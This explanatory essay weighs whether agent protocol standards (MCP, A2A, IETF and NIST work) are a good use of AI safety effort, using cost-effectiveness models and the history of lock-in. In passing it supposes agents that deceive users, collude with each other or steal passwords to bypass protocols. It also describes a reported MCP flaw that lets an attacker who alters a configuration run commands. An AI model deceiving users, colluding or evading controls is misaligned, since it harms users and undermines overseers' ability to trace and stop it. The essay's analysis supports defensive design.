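# Whether agent standards work is a good use of scarce AI safety effort

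## What agent standards are and why safety researchers are asked to help write them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software or services for a person or organisation. A system that reserves a hotel room is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends one is not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes agents as usually built from at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to act with.

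Most of what an agent acts on belongs to somebody else, so the two sides need common rules. An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules by which agents connect to tools, services or other agents. It becomes a standard when many independent developers build to it, whether because a standards body (an organisation with open, formal procedures for agreeing specifications) has approved it or because everyone else uses it. Agent standards work means writing, reviewing, testing or implementing the specifications that govern how agents connect, identify themselves and receive authority.

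### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller in Chicago tells an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for under $2,000, with a restaurant table on the last evening.

The conversation between the traveller and the agent needs few common rules, because each agent can deal with its own user in its own way. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion piece, takes this view using a similar example, a restaurant booking. Common rules become necessary when one organisation's agent has to work with another organisation's software.

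An agent booking a trip has to search for flights, but every airline's booking system has its own commands, so the agent's developer has to write a separate connector for each airline. If the airlines adopt a common format, each one publishes a list of operations ("search flights", "hold a seat") and their required inputs, and any agent that follows the format can use them. If the hotel runs its own agent, the two agents also need a way to hand over a task and report back on it.

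The airline wants to know what is sending it requests. Its servers already receive automated requests from price scrapers and bots that hoard seats, and a program can put any name on a request. To show where a request came from, the agent's operator signs it with a private key, and the airline checks the signature against the operator's published public key. A valid signature establishes who sent the request, but not whether the agent is behaving well or whether someone in Chicago actually wanted a ticket.

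So the agent also has to show who authorised it. The crude method is to give it the traveller's password, which lets it do everything the traveller can do. Delegation, the passing of limited authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, is safer. The traveller signs in to the airline directly and approves one narrow permission, and the airline issues a token, a piece of data that stands for that permission and expires. OAuth, the existing standard by which people grant apps limited access to their accounts, covers the simple version of this. Delegation is harder when the agent passes the dinner booking to a restaurant-booking agent, which passes the payment to yet another, because the last company in the chain receives a request from a program it has never dealt with. Asking the traveller to confirm every step is not a reliable fix, because people who see too many prompts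 stop reading them.

Finally, someone may need to stop all the agents. Closing the app halts the traveller's own agent, but the hotel's agent and the payment agent may already hold tasks and tokens. Each must accept a cancellation or check before acting that its authority is still valid. A mandatory way to revoke an agent's authority is an example of a provision, meaning one requirement or feature in a specification. No single developer can supply this provision, because it works only if every company in the chain implements it.

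### MCP and A2A

Two protocols handle much of the work of connecting agents to other systems and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data, such as the airline's booking system. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents exchange tasks and messages, as the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent do. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A2A's first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let a reader check who issued them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

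The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts both protocols (Agentic AI Foundation, *Projects*). It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF in December 2025, when MCP's developer kits were being downloaded more than 97 million times a month, according to the announcement on the protocol's own site (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A2A spent its first year in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio and moved to the AAIF in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

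The host has limited say over the protocols. AAIF's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, and The Stack reported that eight companies each paid $350,000 for influence at that level. MCP's existing maintainers still control its text.

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many others besides these two. One is Agentic Resource Discovery, whose specification has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Another is a proposal to move agent traffic off HTTP, the protocol that carries the web. An analyst Branscombe interviewed called the situation a "land grab".

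### The formal bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic specifications. Its Web Bot Auth group is working on the signature problem from the trip, which is how to cryptographically authenticate automated programs that visit websites. A second group, AI Preferences, is writing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. Flanagan (2026) stresses in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that this remit is narrow, and that the group does not try to enforce the preferences or detect who ignores them. Communication between agents came up at a side meeting in Montreal in late 2025, attended by 125 people in person and about as many online. The organisers then set out to draft a charter, which defines what a working group may work on.

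The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web, including formats for digital credentials that an agent could present on someone's behalf. One of its community groups is drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer functions to an agent in the browser. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth, and has a community group on AI and identity. Its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, judged that existing frameworks handle simple agents but listed delegated authority among the long-term open questions. In its March 2026 reply to a US government consultation, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the gap was between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have deployed. ISO and IEC, international bodies made up of national standards organisations, run a joint committee on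 AI. Its best-known products are a common vocabulary and a standard for how organisations manage AI, neither of which specifies message formats.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, and its guidelines are voluntary. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative has three pillars:

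- support for industry-led standards and for US leadership in international standards bodies, through meetings, analyses of gaps and voluntary guidelines;
- support for community-led open-source protocols, for which the National Science Foundation provides money;
- research on agent security and identity, including security evaluations that protocol designers can use.

(Readers who look for the centre's later work will meet a different name. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported, and by October NIST was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same office.)

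Twelve days before the launch, another part of NIST had proposed a practical project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists MCP, OAuth and OpenID Connect among the candidates. It also notes that the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least for now. To an airline, a stranger's booking agent, like the one in the Lisbon trip, is an external agent of this kind. NIST is starting with agents inside a company, where one employer controls most of the chain, and may address the harder case of external agents later.

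### Formal and de facto standards

MCP and A2A are de facto standards, meaning they became common through use without a formal body's approval. A person would have to take different steps to get the revocation provision adopted in a de facto standard than in a formal one.

At the IETF, anyone can join a mailing list and submit a draft without paying a membership fee or having an employer's backing. If no existing group covers the topic, its supporters ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, a meeting to find out whether enough people want the work and agree on the problem. The IETF may then charter a working group. The author spends months or years answering objections, revising the text and checking that independently written programs based on it work together, until the chairs judge that the group has reached rough consensus. ISO is less open to individuals, who take part through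 their national standards organisation. At the W3C, anyone can join a community group, but joining a working group, which writes the formal standards, normally requires belonging to a member organisation or being invited.

With MCP, the same person writes a proposal in the project's public repository, finds a maintainer to sponsor it, and builds a working prototype. The maintainers then decide whether to accept it. This can go much faster, and the developers who will ship the feature are often already in the discussion. But the maintainers are a small group, and a newcomer whose proposal they reject has little formal recourse.

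The IETF opinion piece argues that work done in a standards body usually reaches far more widely than a single vendor's work. MCP's first year fits that claim poorly, because the protocol spread across the major AI platforms before any standards body had worked on it. A safety researcher who waited for the formal process would have missed the period when its basic design took shape. How hard such designs are to change later is a separate and important question.

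### How the question reached safety researchers

People concerned with severe harm from advanced AI were discussing standards well before agent protocols existed. In 2019 Peter Cihon published *Standards for AI Governance* with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. He worried that competition would lead developers and governments to underinvest in safety, and he thought international standards could spread good practice and build trust between rivals. Institutions for drafting such standards already existed, as did ways to get organizations to follow them even when they were nominally voluntary. The leading AI laboratories were mostly not taking part, and Cihon urged people with relevant expertise to get involved.

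In 2022, the EA Forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* renewed the call. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post proposed safety practices to standardise and suggested bringing safety expertise into existing standards bodies, but cautioned that researchers' time is scarce. Some replies were sceptical.

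In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed "standards and monitoring" among four main ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, alongside alignment research, careful AI companies and information security. His example was a rule against deploying an AI system that seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, unless there is strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. He envisaged a few companies adopting the rule voluntarily, while those that refused would damage their reputation and struggle to recruit. Evaluators and auditors would gain experience, and governments would eventually adopt the resulting standards. Karnofsky expected early versions to be easy to game but thought they would still change behaviour.

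All three were writing about safety standards for AI development, which concern what a developer must test, document or refrain from doing. An agent protocol instead specifies the messages that programs exchange once somebody has decided to deploy an agent, and a dangerous model can follow it perfectly. Karnofsky's route from voluntary rule to regulation therefore does not carry over without further argument, because a government that copied MCP into law would still have no test for whether a model is safe to release. Some objections to safety standards do not carry over either. Critics fear that careful developers will slow down while careless ones race ahead, but everyone who wants to connect through a protocol must use its core message format. The absence that troubled Cihon in 2019 also does not apply to agent protocols, since Anthropic and OpenAI co-founded the body that hosts MCP.

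The case for safety researchers taking part is that some controls only work when many companies implement them in the same way, so somebody has to write them into the common specification. These include revoking an agent's access, proving its identity and recording who authorised what. If agents come to handle a large share of business and government, people's ability to trace a misbehaving agent and cut off its access may depend on those controls. The specifications are still changing, and several of the venues are open to anyone willing to read drafts. A person who thinks about agents that deceive their users, or that cooperate with each other in unwanted ways, may notice a gap that an engineer concerned with ordinary fraud would not. If early choices also last, one well-placed provision could remain useful for years after its author has moved on to other work.

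One argument against this work is that airlines and banks already want most of these controls for commercial reasons and employ specialists to get them, so a safety researcher might spend a year on a provision that would have been included anyway. A protocol also constrains only the software that uses it, and an agent that steals a password or exploits a flaw in a server bypasses it. Successful standards could also add to the risk. NIST's stated purpose is for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence", and smoother connections give agents more to act on, including agents nobody should trust. The researcher could instead work on alignment, on evaluating dangerous capabilities, or on regulation that applies to the developers themselves.

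## How to estimate what a year of standards work is worth

A short calculation can combine the arguments for and against spending a year on a revocation provision. The answer will be rough, but the calculation shows which disagreements affect it most.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Its organisations often compare problems on three factors. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now. Karnofsky first proposed the framework, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses it to choose causes.

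80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the factors into quantities (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives careers advice). In effect they are three fractions:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ one extra person

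Multiplying the three cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per extra person. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it, and 50 people work on it now. One more person increases the effort by 2%, so a year of that person's work is worth about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 units.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their totals differ by at least four points (a factor of 100). They also warn that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones, as malaria does against global health. "Revocation in MCP" would likewise look more pressing than "AI governance", partly because it was singled out as a promising part of a broader problem.

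The existing effort is also hard to count, because companies pay engineers to work on many of the same controls for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness, then lowers the tractability score to account for the rest. Anyone who uses the high neglectedness score without lowering tractability will overrate the work.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to judge. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the organization now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more, because a problem that looks hopeless in year two can become tractable by year five.

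The main published criticism is that the framework is redundant. Anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows what an extra person would achieve, and doesn't need to ask how neglected the problem is. The critics would estimate the effect of extra effort directly where possible, and use the three factors only for problems too poorly understood for that. Defenders reply that people's intuitions are often more reliable for the separate factors than for their product. That seems right for comparing malaria with nuclear war.

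Neglectedness also counts in a problem's favour only if returns diminish, so that each extra person achieves less than the one before. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) points out that with linear returns the newest worker has as much impact as the average one, however many people already work on the problem.

### A formula for one provision

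With agent standards a direct estimate is possible, at least in outline, because a person can aim at one provision in one specification. For the revocation rule, the value of the work is

V = a × (p1 − p0) × r × max(0, min(L, T − d))

where

- a is the chance that developers come to use the specification widely;
- p1 is the chance that the provision is in it if the added person takes part, and p0 the chance if that person stays away, so the difference depends on what the companies would have written anyway;
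- r is the harm averted per year of use, which depends on the kinds of harm a protocol can reach at all;
- L is the number of years the provision lasts, which is longer if early choices are costly to change;
- d is the delay in years before it takes effect, including drafting, approval and the time companies need to build it;
- T is the number of years, counted from now, during which it can still affect outcomes.

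The last bracket is the number of years the provision is useful. The provision takes effect in year d and stops mattering after year T, so this number is either T − d or the number of years the provision lasts, whichever is smaller. If the provision takes effect after year T, the number is zero. Someone who expects the world's handling of advanced AI to be settled, well or badly, within six years would set T at 6.

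As an example with invented numbers, let a = 0.3, p1 − p0 = 0.05, r = 2 units, L = 5, T = 6 and d = 2. The provision has four useful years, so V = 0.3 × 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.12 units. If the same provision takes the standards body three years longer, so that d = 5, one useful year remains and V falls to 0.03 units.

MacAskill and colleagues use a similar product, multiplying a change's significance (value per unit of time), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (the share of that duration that would not otherwise have happened). Suppose the added person raises the chance of the revocation rule from 0.20 to 0.25. Significance is 2 units a year, expected persistence is 0.3 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.3 years, and contingency is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. The product is again 0.12. This form makes it easier to see that four-fifths of the rule's expected duration would have happened without the added person.

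### Which terms move the answer

The table halves and doubles each term of the example while the others stay put. The starting value of V is 0.12.

| Term | Starting value | V if halved | V if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| p1 − p0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| r | 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| L | 5 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| T | 6 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| d | 2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Doubling L adds no value here, because the provision already outlasts the period in which it matters. So the argument that standards work is worth doing because early choices last also depends on T being long. With T at 20, raising L from 5 to 10 doubles the value, from 0.15 to 0.30.

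Some terms are more uncertain than others, but halving and doubling treats them all alike. A chance cannot exceed 1, so even certain adoption would raise V only to 0.4. The timing terms can reduce V to zero, but in this example they cannot raise it above 0.15 unless L also grows. By contrast, two informed people could easily disagree about r by a factor of 100. The value of p1 − p0 could be 0.2 for a respected author who spots a gap nobody else has noticed, or zero for the fifth person to request the same feature. So r and p1 − p0 deserve most of the research effort, followed by a check that the provision will not be late.

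The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) has done a calculation of this kind for its work with a national standards authority. The charity tested paint sold in Malawi, found high levels of lead and took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which committed to enforcing limits. LEEP assumed that Malawi would have regulated lead paint eventually and credited itself only with making this happen eight years sooner. Its median estimate was $14 for each year of healthy life saved, or the equivalent. Assuming five years instead of eight raised the cost to $18. Cutting the assumed share of childhood lead exposure that comes from paint from 20% to 5% raised it to $48, so the estimate depended far more on how much harm the rule could prevent than on how much sooner it took effect.

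Likewise, if companies would have added revocation to agent protocols two years later anyway, L should be 2, however long the text lasts. The example then gives 0.06.

### When the provision does harm

The value of r can be negative. A record of who authorised each action helps an investigator, but a thief who copies it learns where people travel and what they buy. A revocation channel with weak security could let an attacker shut down a hospital's agents. At r = −2 the example gives −0.12, and the factors that made the work attractive, including a persuasive author and wide adoption, now increase the harm.

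Usually nobody knows for certain whether r is positive or negative. If there is an 80% chance that the provision prevents 3 units of harm a year and a 20% chance that it causes 2, the expected r is 2, as in the example. At even odds it is 0.5, and V drops to 0.03. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* recommends checking that the worst plausible case is acceptable, as well as looking at the average.

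### Comparing with the best alternative

Dividing V, the value of a piece of work, by the person-years it takes gives the value per person-year. If the revocation rule takes half a year, the example yields 0.24 units per person-year. If it takes two years of drafts, meetings and test software, it yields 0.06. Someone who improves several provisions in the same year should add up the values of those improvements before dividing.

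The estimate means little until we compare it with one for the best other work the same person could do. Both estimates need to use the same unit of harm and be equally sceptical. Comparing a cautious figure for standards work with a hopeful one for alignment work would not show which is the better use of that person's time.

It is often easier to work out how much the added person would have to raise the chance of inclusion for standards work to beat the best alternative. Suppose that alternative is worth 0.1 units a year. With the example's other numbers, a year on the revocation rule is worth more only if the added person raises the chance by more than 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 2 × 4), or about four percentage points. Someone who knows the working group may be able to say whether an increase of that size is plausible, even if they could not have estimated it from scratch.

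### Why averages mislead

The marginal value of standards work is what one more person adds. It can be much lower than the average value, which is the total achievement divided by the number of people who took part. Gregory Lewis estimated both values for British doctors in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*. Dividing the benefits of British medicine among British doctors gives about 70 lives saved per doctor over a career. Lewis then compared countries and found that ill health falls steeply as the number of doctors rises from zero to about 50 per 100,000 people, but the curve is almost flat by 300, the British figure. On that curve, one additional doctor saves about seven lives. Lewis lowered his guess to one or two after allowing for national wealth, the contribution of nurses and other staff, and the applicant who would otherwise have taken the place at medical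 school.

When Lewis left clinical practice, his colleagues took over his most important work and dropped the least important of their own. A working group that loses a reviewer can do the same.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a revocation rule has a 20% chance of inclusion if no safety specialist takes part, 30% with one, 44% with nine and 45% with ten. The ten specialists add an average of 2.5 percentage points each, but the first adds ten points and the tenth adds one. With the example's other terms unchanged, the first specialist's work is worth 0.24 units and the tenth's is worth 0.024. Even a true report that safety participants have been effective could therefore be a poor reason to become the eleventh.

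Returns can also increase at first, because one person may have to write the draft and another the independent software that proves it works. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem but might increase at very small scales. Credit is also harder to assign when the work needs both people. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, objects to measuring impact as the value of the world with a person minus its value without them, because this gives wrong answers when several people contribute. If a gain of 0.12 requires both the drafter and the programmer, each can claim all of it, and the claims add up to 0.24. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined, and gives them 0.06 each. The simple difference is still the right figure for a programmer deciding whether to help a drafter who is already committed, but a funder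 paying both should count the gain only once.

The 0.12 in the example is an average over a 1.5% chance of averting 8 units of harm and a 98.5% chance of changing nothing. Coefficient Giving likewise expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good its grants do. If ten people each spent a year on separate provisions, each with a 1.5% chance of success, there would be about an 86% chance that none of them made any difference. A string of failures or one famous success would therefore be weak evidence about how much a year of this work is worth on average.

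### How far to trust the result

Multiplying best guesses can give the wrong answer even when each guess is right on average because, as MacAskill and colleagues note, the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. Specifications that are likely to spread attract large companies, and a newcomer may change less when those companies are involved. Suppose it is equally likely that a = 0.5 with p1 − p0 = 0.01, or that a = 0.1 with p1 − p0 = 0.09. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05, but the expected value is 0.056 units, less than half of the 0.12 that comes from multiplying the averages.

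Uncertainty about time has a similar effect. If T is equally likely to be 3 or 9, its average is still 6, but the average number of useful years falls from 4 to 3, because a five-year provision lasts only five years however late the deadline is.

The formula also treats *a* as fixed, though a burdensome provision might drive developers to a rival protocol. It leaves out what the person learns and the contacts that make a second attempt easier.

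LEEP's estimate had similar limits, despite better data. Its 2024 model of paint programmes in 13 countries put the cost at $4.49 per year of healthy life or equivalent, with a 90% interval from $0.78 to $12.93. The team set the input ranges by intuition, and the interval does not cover the chance that the model's structure is wrong. The model also leaves out what the money might have done elsewhere. Nobody has an equivalent of blood tests or paint samples for agent protocols, so a realistic interval would be far wider. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, which is a reason to want standards work to look clearly better than the alternative before spending a year on it.

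Better records of who contributed what would help with these estimates. Commenting on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, Cihon said that measuring the effect of standards engagement is itself challenging, and urged participants to publish their contributions so that researchers can study them. The IETF's mailing lists and MCP's repository are already public, so anyone can look up who first proposed a provision and who else was asking for it. These records are decent evidence about p0, but we can't be sure from them what the others would have done without the first person.

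## How early protocol choices become hard to change

In the worked example, the value of the revocation rule depended partly on how long it would last. A rule can stay in a specification for decades or disappear at the next revision. Much of the difference comes from lock-in, in which a choice persists because each user would lose more than they would gain by changing it. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how common lock-in is and how much harm it does.

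### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for many adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology is also worth more to an adopter the more people have already chosen it, as a protocol is worth more to a developer when more tools support it. Adopters pick whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and keep it.

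Take two agent protocols that nobody uses yet. A developer who prefers A values A at 10 points and B at 8, and a developer who prefers B values them the other way round. Each existing user of a protocol adds one point to its value. (The starting values are Arthur's, as Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces them, but existing users count for ten times as much here, to keep the run short.) Suppose the first seven developers arrive like this:

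| Developer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |

Developer 6 prefers B but picks A, because A already has four users and B has one. Every later developer will also pick A. A won because three developers who liked it happened to arrive in a row, not because it was better. If developers 3, 4 and 5 had preferred B, B would have won.

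*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) treats the lead of one technology over another as a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, until it reaches an absorbing barrier and the contest is over. If a lead of three for either side is enough, a fair walk takes nine choices on average to reach it. In Arthur's own example, existing users have a weaker effect on later choices, so the lead must exceed 20, which takes 441 choices on average. The more developers gain from sharing a protocol, the fewer of them choose before the contest is over.

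The compensation needed to correct the choice also grows steadily with delay. Developer 6 would have needed slightly more than one point to choose B. Once A has 100 users and B still has one, the same developer would need more than 97 points.

Everyone can also end up with the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A starts at 10 points and B at 4, but for every ten users A gains one point and B gains three. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets the users that would make it attractive. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31 with the same number of users.

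Arthur's model makes the strong assumptions that adopters cannot wait or coordinate and that nobody owns either technology or can subsidise it. It also assumes that each adopter keeps the version available when they adopt it, whereas protocol users can install updates. Arthur also found that two technologies can share the market if the gains from extra users level off.

### The typewriter keyboard

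*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The result was close to QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without these bars did not have the jamming problem. Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. By 1905 the main makers of the rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

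David attributed the outcome to three conditions: typists' skills had to match their machines, each layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

Lock-in can outlast the equipment that caused it. Puffert's example is the railway gauge that George Stephenson adopted from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. None of the original track or rolling stock remains in use, but each new piece had to fit what was already there. Similarly, a company can rewrite its own agent in a month, and coding agents may shorten that further, but the new version still has to work with everyone else's agents.

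*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the claim that QWERTY is a bad layout. David had cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching typists to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. But Puffert points out that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which was that independent typing schools taught it first. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that an early lead can last for a century, though it does little to show that such leads cause much damage.

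### When persistence is an error

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis later separated harmless persistence from the kind that people should fix, using the contest between two video-recorder formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. If the formats were equally good, VHS's early lead did no harm. If Beta turned out to be better in ways nobody could have known, buyers might regret the outcome, but they had made no mistake. The result was a remediable error only if people could have known that Beta was better and had a workable way to get it.

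Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that fixable errors are common, because somebody can usually profit by correcting them. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money once it has spread. If organising a switch would cost more than it gained, they regard keeping the existing technology as efficient. Puffert replies that people rarely have good foresight about new technologies, so inferior choices can persist even if everyone acted rationally.

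If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, companies will add a missing provision once it is worth its cost to them, and a safety researcher who gets it in early only brings it forward by a year or two. But their argument assumes that someone can profit from the fix. An agent that nobody can stop may harm people who have no contract with any of the companies involved, and no vendor can charge those people for preventing the harm. Errors of that sort could last even if every company understood them. A researcher who notices a gap that engineers have missed can also make it possible to avoid an error that they could not have foreseen.

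### Internet protocols

Every device on the internet needs an address. IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. In the mid-1990s the IETF published IPv6, which has room for vastly more. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, reported that the transition to IPv6 was still in progress 21 years later.

The original plan was to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side and then retire IPv4. But a website that added IPv6 gained almost nothing, because everyone it wanted to reach already had IPv4. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one address, which kept IPv4 working well enough and weakened the case for leaving it. Japan and South Korea offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore imposed mandates, mostly to little effect. IPv6 deployment rose significantly only some years after regional registries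 had run out of IPv4 addresses. Joint events at which competitors agreed to switch on IPv6 also helped, because none risked losing customers to the others if something broke.

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal congestion without discarding data, was easier to deploy. Servers began to accept ECN by default when another machine requested it, but did not request it themselves, so their operators took almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Even then, the major operating systems on users' machines did not request it by default. Six years is fast by the internet's standards, but it equals T in the earlier example.

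Designers have often added security late. Thaler and Aboba compared successful and unsuccessful protocols in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF. The successful ones usually met a real need and benefited early adopters before everyone else joined. Good technical design had little effect on initial success, and security flaws did not seem to limit it, since attackers often ignore a protocol until it is widespread. Early HTTP did not protect credit card numbers, and its basic login sent passwords in readable text. The first version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, let an attacker sit between the two ends and impersonate each to the other.

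HTTP and SSH spread anyway, and their designers improved them afterwards. Many successful protocols began outside the IETF, which helped to improve them only once they were clearly successful. So a provision missing from the first version may still be added later, if the protocol leaves room for it. But the pressure to add it tends to come after attacks have begun. Thaler and Aboba warn that some early multiplayer games failed after a promising start because they lacked sufficient protection against cheating.

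A protocol can also lose its room for change. Designers often leave extension points, such as version numbers or reserved fields. If nobody uses them, programmers write software that assumes they will never vary, and the first real use breaks it. Thaler says that HTTP's version number had "rusted" in this way, because many programs ignored or misread it. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, argue that designers can keep a protocol changeable by using its new features regularly. Some designers put dummy values in unused extension points, a practice known as "greasing", so that other people's software has to handle variation.

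An empty "revocation" field, with the details left for later, would therefore be worth little. SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, originally had a similar "security" field, which later caused problems because the designers had not known how people would use it. The group behind HTTP/2 avoided such fields where it saw no immediate need for them. It had tested a way for two machines to agree on a new version, and expected that replacing the whole protocol would be easier than keeping unused extension points working.

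### The dispute over MCP's local connections

Agent protocols are young, but MCP already provides evidence both for and against early lock-in. It spread fast enough to make lock-in plausible. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* lists OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools among the adopters.

The flaw in that headline involves tools that run on the same machine as the AI application. The application starts such a tool by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (STDIO), the basic channels programs use to pass text. An attacker who can change the configuration can therefore choose which command the machine runs.

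OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described four families of attack that use this behaviour. The company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a harmless test entry into nine of the eleven MCP directories they tried. They estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. They asked Anthropic to change its official developer kits to restrict which commands an application could run.

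Anthropic declined, and called the behaviour "expected". OX says that Anthropic regards the design as a secure default and leaves developers to check inputs, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record. Other vendors gave similar answers, according to *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replied that users have to approve configuration changes. The post adds that Anthropic later amended its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO.

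OX says that one change to the official kits would have protected every project built on them. OX sells software that detects these configurations, so it has a commercial interest in the flaw. If OX is right, the default would have been fairly easy to change, and Anthropic kept it because it disagreed about whose job the checking is, not because of lock-in. A list of permitted commands would also have blocked legitimate tools that were not on it. Still, the permissive default made work for developers of separate products, including LiteLLM and DocsGPT, who had to patch their own software. A reviewer who had won the argument for a stricter default in 2024 would have spared them that work.

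### The break of July 2026

A few months later, MCP's maintainers changed much more than OX had asked for. Under the November 2025 version, an application and a server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID that every later request had to include. Large services run many machines behind one address. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that a request failed if it reached a machine with no record of its session, so operators had to route each user back to the same machine or share session records between machines.

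The version of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) called the release the largest revision since launch and warned of breaking changes. Developers had ten weeks to test the final draft. Anyone who had built on the experimental feature for long-running tasks had to move to a new design, and the release began phasing out three core features. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) described how the changes affected advertising companies.

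About twenty months after MCP's launch, when it had millions of downloads a month, its maintainers could still replace part of the protocol's foundations. This is strong evidence that early choices in MCP were not permanent.

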